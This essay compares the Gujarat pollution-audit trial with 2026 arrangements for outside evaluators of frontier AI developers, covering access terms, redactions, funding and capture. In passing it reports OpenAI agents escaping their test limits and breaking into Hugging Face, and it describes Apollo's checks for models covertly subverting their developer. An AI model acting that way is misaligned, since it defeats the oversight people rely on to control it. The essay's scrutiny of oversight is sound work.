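Across all pollutants, about 56% of the back-check readings under the old system met the legal limit. Auditors falsely reported compliance for another 29%. The new system cut this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some plants did not submit reports, and the dirtiest may have been less likely to submit them. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated fall to 19 points.

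Even among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, the share of readings reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come from recruiting firms that were more honest. The extra income can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work at all its plants.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that auditors had been slanting their reports because of how they were hired, paid and checked. A plant did not need to bribe its auditor, because an auditor who reported the truth could expect to lose the next contract. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's account of concealment, with repeat business as the reward. But the Gujarat auditors invented readings instead of hiding them, which they could do because nobody repeated the measurements.

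Under the old system, everyone expected the audit reports to be slanted, so the regulator wasn't fooled by them. But it couldn't tell which plants were clean, and so it lost most of the value of the audits.

#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

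Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The number of plants meeting the legal limits did not rise much. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. Better information changed what plants did because the regulator was willing to act on it. The regulator rarely shut a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it ordered or threatened this in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

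The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had bad records and also had high levels of other pollutants.

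#### Why the trial can't separate the four changes

Every plant under the new system got all four changes, so the trial can show that the package worked but not how much each change contributed or whether a cheaper version would have done as well. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups with about 30 plants in each, too few plants per group to measure most effects reliably.

The four changes also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Back-checks alone would give auditors a reason to be accurate, but a reputation for leniency would still help them win business. Random assignment at the old fee would leave auditors without enough money to take the measurements. Adding up the separate effects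 of the four changes might therefore give the wrong estimate of their combined effect, even if someone had measured each one.

Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, so the timing gives some evidence about their effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomize the timing. They had also just shown auditors how accurate they had been in the first year, and that alone might have made them more careful.

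There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect on their own. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system began reporting more accurately at other plants under that system, probably because they realised those might be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have begun to collude with the people checking them.

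The method also suits pollution unusually well because a second team can sample the same pipe with the same equipment and expect a similar result. An aviation regulator could check only a few of the judgements in a safety assessment that way.

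## How AI evaluators get access and on what terms

Gujarat's government required factories to admit an auditor three times a year, but most AI evaluators get access only if a developer agrees. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described evaluators' weak bargaining position. Most outside assessments relied on public products and public information. When developers shared more, they usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they had a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

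Several contributors to that paper aren't neutral, because they work for evaluators, which would like more access. But the terms made public since then mostly fit the paper's description. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. In January the paper put the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

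METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, depends heavily on invitations from developers. It lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, and developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers release for anyone to download.

METR relies on donations rather than developers for money, and it takes no payment for this work. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It still needs developers to give it access and free tokens, which let it use their models at no charge.

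METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what an evaluator may concede to get several developers to take part at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its own information could appear in the public report, but none had the right to approve the report itself. METR considered this a real improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

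But a company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its information, without anyone outside finding out. METR offered this option partly because its work depends on good relations with developers. Readers of a report produced on these terms can't tell whether a company with worse results took part and left. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

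Evaluators have some influence over the agenda. METR has published proposals for what outsiders should examine, including whether training may suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up research. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made later in 2026 cover several of these questions. Developers also need credible evaluators to check their safety claims if they want the public to believe them.

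### Anthropic's pledge and its October terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

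Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information instead and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

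Anthropic has a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report, but no veto over what METR publishes. Under the October terms, the redaction right covers only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

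Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic pays for its arrangement with Accenture, but not for the one with METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. One of the four changes in the Gujarat trial was to pay auditors from a central fund.

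### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's longest published investigation inside Anthropic began in August, before Amodei's pledge, and had broader redaction terms than those Anthropic announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Outsiders care because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone outside can follow.

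Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staff time at about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, less than EPA staff once spent in a single week on the comments on one rule. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures for computing power and staffing, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it could not rerun Anthropic's tests on them, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat had repeated the auditors'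 readings.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main numerical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into a single score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
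|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include, so the wider range better reflects how much the team didn't know. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

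Inside access affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models make that argument harder to defend. With them included, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

#### What Anthropic removed

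For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and to say whether its own findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

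Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy on responsible scaling, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what sped up Anthropic's research would presumably interest its competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI has reason not to want it published.

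It also makes the gaps hard to interpret. Readers of METR's assessment can't assume that the missing information was unfavourable to Anthropic, as a regulator often can with a company, because Anthropic would want to hide a useful research method whether or not it reflected well on the company's safety. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR said that they had to do so more than it would have liked.

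In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm has to pay the overseer to stay silent. Anthropic did not need to, because its contract let it remove the evidence. But METR had the right to say that evidence had been removed, so outsiders at least knew that it existed and who had it.

The terms also left METR free to disagree with Anthropic. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. METR read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk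 from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic narrowed the scope more quietly. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on this. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that nobody outside Anthropic verified the division, but it couldn't make Anthropic finish the check.

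### OpenAI's November agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called a first phase. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms.

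OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The initial assessments focus on how well OpenAI aligns and controls models during training and internal use, before public release.

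Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who run them, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage it;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them;
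- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR has more freedom within a narrower area. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR decides what to investigate within that run, and can test checkpoints and read records of what the models did. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it stops OpenAI from offering one it already knows is trouble-free, but METR's findings may not apply to OpenAI's other runs. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of how OpenAI monitors its models.

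Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider who wants to know whether to trust OpenAI will probably learn more from Apollo or METR. The remaining assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems.

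#### What Apollo may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages models to do and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This limit could be hard to enforce because the record of an embarrassing failure may also contain trade secrets. As at Anthropic, the evaluator may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

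Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

There is a reasonable case for this. An engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and an attestation puts the company on record, which should make it more careful about what it confirms. But the company wouldn't confirm some of the most useful things an insider can say. No document would have proved what the New York Fed supervisor told Beim about capture, for example. Under Apollo's terms, Beim could have reported only that the bank declined to attest to something.

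#### Does this keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies undertook to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord, but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

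On the published wording, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Assessors get "some of the same" resources, chosen to suit each assessment, which is less than an employee in a comparable job would have. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or open another file, but an assessor with access to selected records has to know what to request. OpenAI's best reply is that it has described this as only a first phase. Whether it has broken the promise depends on how much more access the next phase gives.

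Anthropic's terms are more generous on paper, but the difference is smaller than the two announcements suggest. METR's November assessment shows that an evaluator can see a lot at Anthropic and still be unable to publish most of its best evidence. The narrower redaction categories of October may help, but they still include model architecture, which a company could interpret broadly.

### Government testers

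The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, often before release. They have more authority behind them than METR or Apollo, but their access has also depended mainly on agreements with developers. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release.

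In Britain, AI developers' commitments were still voluntary in September 2026. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the minister for AI after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and broke into Hugging Face. The letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asks whether the government thinks developers' "current voluntary commitments" are still sufficient or is considering new legal requirements.

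The US executive order of June 2026 made the government's request for early access more formal by calling for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

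An American developer can therefore refuse to join the framework, but the government has shown it can take products off the market under another law. This gives CAISI some of the FAA's bargaining power. That power is less predictable than the FAA's, because FAA applicants know in advance what they must submit and what happens if they don't. The public also knows less about the terms. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

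### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne asked for the unredacted version of METR's assessment by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction.

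Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and refused. In a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave these reasons for the redactions as a whole and did not address each one. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

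Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that reasons for not publishing information do not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises AI, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced a concern that developers put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

Byrne's point about confidentiality is strong. Anthropic says it worries that competitors would learn from the evidence, and a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk, though it could still leak. Brundage and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement in January, in which auditors and companies would publish a redacted version and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic can reply that METR has already seen the evidence on the public's behalf. But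 a legislature deciding whether to regulate the company may reasonably want more than a single nonprofit's reading of evidence that METR itself said was open to several interpretations.

### The terms compared

The table lists the main private arrangements of 2026. METR takes no payment under any of them, though developers give it free access and tokens.

| | METR's spring pilot with four developers | METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Anthropic's October terms for METR | OpenAI's November agreements |
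|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The most capable internal models and private information | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| **Payment** | None | None | None to METR; Anthropic pays Accenture for separate work | None to METR |
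| **Choice of questions** | METR designed the exercise | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could decline requests | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo tests four agreed claims; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| **Publication** | Companies could redact private information but had no veto over the report | Anthropic could redact anything not already public; METR could say that it had | No veto; redactions only in set categories; METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo needs attestation or independent proof to publish what staff say, and may explain the effect of redactions |
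| **Exit** | A company could leave without the public knowing | Anthropic dropped one planned check, and METR disclosed this | Access rests on Anthropic's public pledge | Apollo's pilot lasts four months |

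## Whether AI evaluators have been drawn towards developers' interests

AI evaluators depend on developers for most of what they examine, which gives developers a way to influence them. Showing capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition would also require evidence that developers had used it, and that evaluators' findings had repeatedly moved away from what the public needed to know. Most of the published case against evaluators is about their exposure to influence: who grants them access, who funds them and whom their staff know.

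Critics make different charges. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move freely among all three. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman refers to "clearly captured evaluations". Gyges finds it strange to speak of regulatory capture, because METR was never a regulator and, in Gyges's view, was never independent of Anthropic. If that is right, no developer had to win METR over, and an investigator would find no point at which its findings changed.

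### Access, editing and free computing

Gyges says METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Some campaigners for stricter AI laws argue that evaluators in this position become the companies' subordinates, helping with their public relations now in the hope that their work will one day stop a dangerous model. The incentive to please developers is real, but it would mostly affect which questions an evaluator asks and how strongly it words the answers, and outsiders can rarely see either effect.

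METR's published terms show where a developer could intervene. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor wording changes and improved some of the methodology.

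Anthropic had a more direct role in METR's summaries of its tests on two unreleased models. In September, METR (2026) said that it had drafted the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR had approved the final version. In November, METR (2026) described the same procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. Both summaries appeared in Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks. METR could have refused to approve the final versions, but readers can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

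METR used a better procedure when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published its reviews of both the February and March versions of the report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could compare the two reviews (METR, 2026).

The Mythos summaries also relied on the developer's evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. This resembles the borrowed analysis that Agrell and Gautier describe, although METR told readers where the evidence came from. A larger staff might have checked more of that evidence. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. A shortage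 of staff limits what METR can discover even if nobody there wants to please Anthropic, so it isn't the same as capture.

METR says that developers also give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges estimates that these are worth millions of dollars, a figure METR's disclosure doesn't confirm, and argues that an organisation can't refuse cash, accept tokens and call itself independent. The tokens METR uses to test a developer's model are a cost of the test, but those it uses for other research and engineering are closer to a donation. Access probably gives developers more influence than tokens do, because METR could buy tokens for released models with some of the $71 million that donors have committed, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

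### Money from people who own shares

METR takes no money from AI companies and says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and a pooled fund at Longview Philanthropy. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

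The critics are more concerned about money that reaches METR indirectly. Gyges traces some of it to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges thinks the people involved probably expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND appears on METR's list of donors, but the list is incomplete.

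Bass (2026) went further in a social media post, claiming that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's disclosure contradicts this, and so does Bass's own account, which traces the money to a foundation that holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, not to Anthropic itself. For the shares to affect a finding, METR's staff would have to expect a harsh report to lower the share price, expect the foundation to have less to give as a result, and care about that enough to change the report. This could happen, but a foundation that pays for AI safety work might also stop supporting an evaluator that was lenient with developers.

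Bak-Coleman makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on what anyone at METR intends. Suppose investors in oil companies funded charities that set up evaluators of oil companies. Few people would accept those evaluators as independent, however honest their staff were. This is a good reason for METR to seek a wider range of donors. But the argument is about whether the public can be expected to trust evaluators, and it would hold even if every finding were correct.

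Some evaluators take money from the companies they examine. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks these companies to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the hope of repeat business, which was the incentive that did the damage in Gujarat.

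AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR would refuse. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but METR's rule is safer because an employee who wants accountability can still own shares in the company.

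### Jobs and friendships

The clearest conflict of interest on record involves METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures for the assessment that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. An evaluator hoping for a job offer has a reason to be gentle, even when the talks are disclosed. METR still criticised Anthropic's public account of its pace, but it is hard to judge from outside how much one person affected a team's report.

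People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Someone who has worked for a company may feel loyal to it or resent it, so these moves don't show which way an evaluator might be biased. Someone who helped assess a model before its release might also be reluctant to find problems that the first assessment missed, but Hewitt's work for OpenAI and Transluce covered different subjects.

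How attractive a developer's job offer is depends partly on what evaluators already earn. Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing "non-profit salaries", but METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make a developer's offer less attractive. However, base salary excludes company shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer.

METR has also acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered unfit to audit it, and that under the same rules METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The rules for accountants are a fair standard to aim for, and Kwak's account of cultural capture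 gives another reason to take such ties seriously.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators in METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. That timing means the investigator wasn't examining a spouse's organisation, but it doesn't show when Christiano and OpenAI first discussed the appointment.

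AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been "small and close-knit", and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Dutch financial supervisors recruit from the industry for the same reason. This explains why ties between evaluators and developers are so common, and it's a good argument against banning them all. But if nearly everyone qualified to evaluate a model has friends at the company that built it, evaluators need stricter rules than a larger field would need about who works on which assessment.

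### AEF-1 and its gaps

The main set of rules for evaluators is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and METR contributed to it. An evaluator can complete the standard's checklist and publish it with a report, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

According to the passages Bak-Coleman quotes, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

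The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. It also says that developers shouldn't own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

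METR's Mythos summaries may not meet that standard. METR had final say over the text, but an evaluator arguably gives up some editorial control when it lets the company edit its draft.

After the first of Bak-Coleman's posts, people involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then read it and published a list of gaps:

| Subject | Gap that Bak-Coleman alleges |
|---|---|
| Employment | The checklist covers jobs that staff hold now, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers |
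| Rival developers | An evaluator must disclose a rival's shareholding, but no rule expressly stops a rival from controlling it |
| Family, friends and colleagues | The rules are too lenient about close personal ties |
| Future access | The standard can't prevent hopes of future access from influencing an evaluation |
| Donors | An evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies |

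The checklist has a gap on employment. METR's evaluator could be discussing a job with Anthropic while METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous work. Scientific journals closed this gap long ago. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR's own policy is also broader than the checklist. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Talks about a job would raise that question, and METR did disclose them. The Forum could fix most of this by adding two or three questions.

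The example of a tie to a rival developer is Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even if it did, Goodfire would have a reason to be hard on OpenAI, or to learn things that a competitor would like to know. Those are reasonable worries, but neither would help OpenAI capture its assessor.

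Future access is a much harder problem because disclosure does little about it. Readers already know that every evaluator hoping to test a developer's next model has the same interest. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum calls on companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. It also calls for funding that evaluators can rely on even when their conclusions are unflattering. But a company could still decline to invite an evaluator back and give some other reason. The Forum acknowledges that its list of conditions isn't comprehensive and that such conditions need to be codified and enforced.

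### Unwelcome findings

METR's May 2026 review shows that METR had not given in completely to Anthropic. The review examined the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, before it could fully automate it.

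On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and recommended that people read the original. METR found a counting error, rejected the company's reasoning and showed how its own text had changed, which makes the review about as independent as one can be when the company supplies most of the evidence.

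In its November review, METR again accepted that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had some basis for telling the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of its report that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic even after reading the same material.

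These reviews are strong evidence against full capture but only weak evidence against milder influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an independent evaluator would publish criticism like METR's in 50% of such cases, one that only softened its findings would do so in 40%, and one that a developer fully controlled would do so in 5%. If we initially thought independence and full control were equally likely, seeing the criticism would cut the probability of full control from 50% to about 9%. The same calculation for independence and softening would cut the probability of softening only from 50% to about 44%. That probability could never fall very far, because any evaluator that wanted to be believed would have to publish some criticism.

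In both reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's argument or its wording but accepted that the risk was low. The risk may in fact have been low, but a developer may also tolerate criticism of its methods as long as the overall verdict is reassuring. The reviews alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A public dispute in which an evaluator called a model dangerous and the developer called it safe would be more informative.

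Softened findings are hard to detect because the first draft usually stays private. For the October review, readers have to rely on METR's statement that the changes were minor. For the Mythos summaries, they know only that METR accepted the final text. Publishing both versions, as METR did in March and May, is the best check available.

A check that evaluators never propose leaves even less evidence. Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divides its computing power, and readers know this only because METR had already started work on it and disclosed the change. If METR's staff had guessed that Anthropic would object and never proposed the check, there would have been nothing to disclose. The October review was narrow for a more ordinary reason. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

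Kempf's study of credit analysts suggests looking for softer treatment by comparing an evaluator's reports on companies it depends on with its reports on companies it doesn't. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' help, so it has no access to those companies to lose. But three reports are too few for a useful comparison, and METR saw far less of those companies' internal evidence than of Anthropic's.

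### The charge of ideological bias

A separate criticism is that evaluators exaggerate the danger of AI. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bass describes an "ideological monoculture" in which fear of AI brings money to evaluators and makes Anthropic's models seem more impressive.

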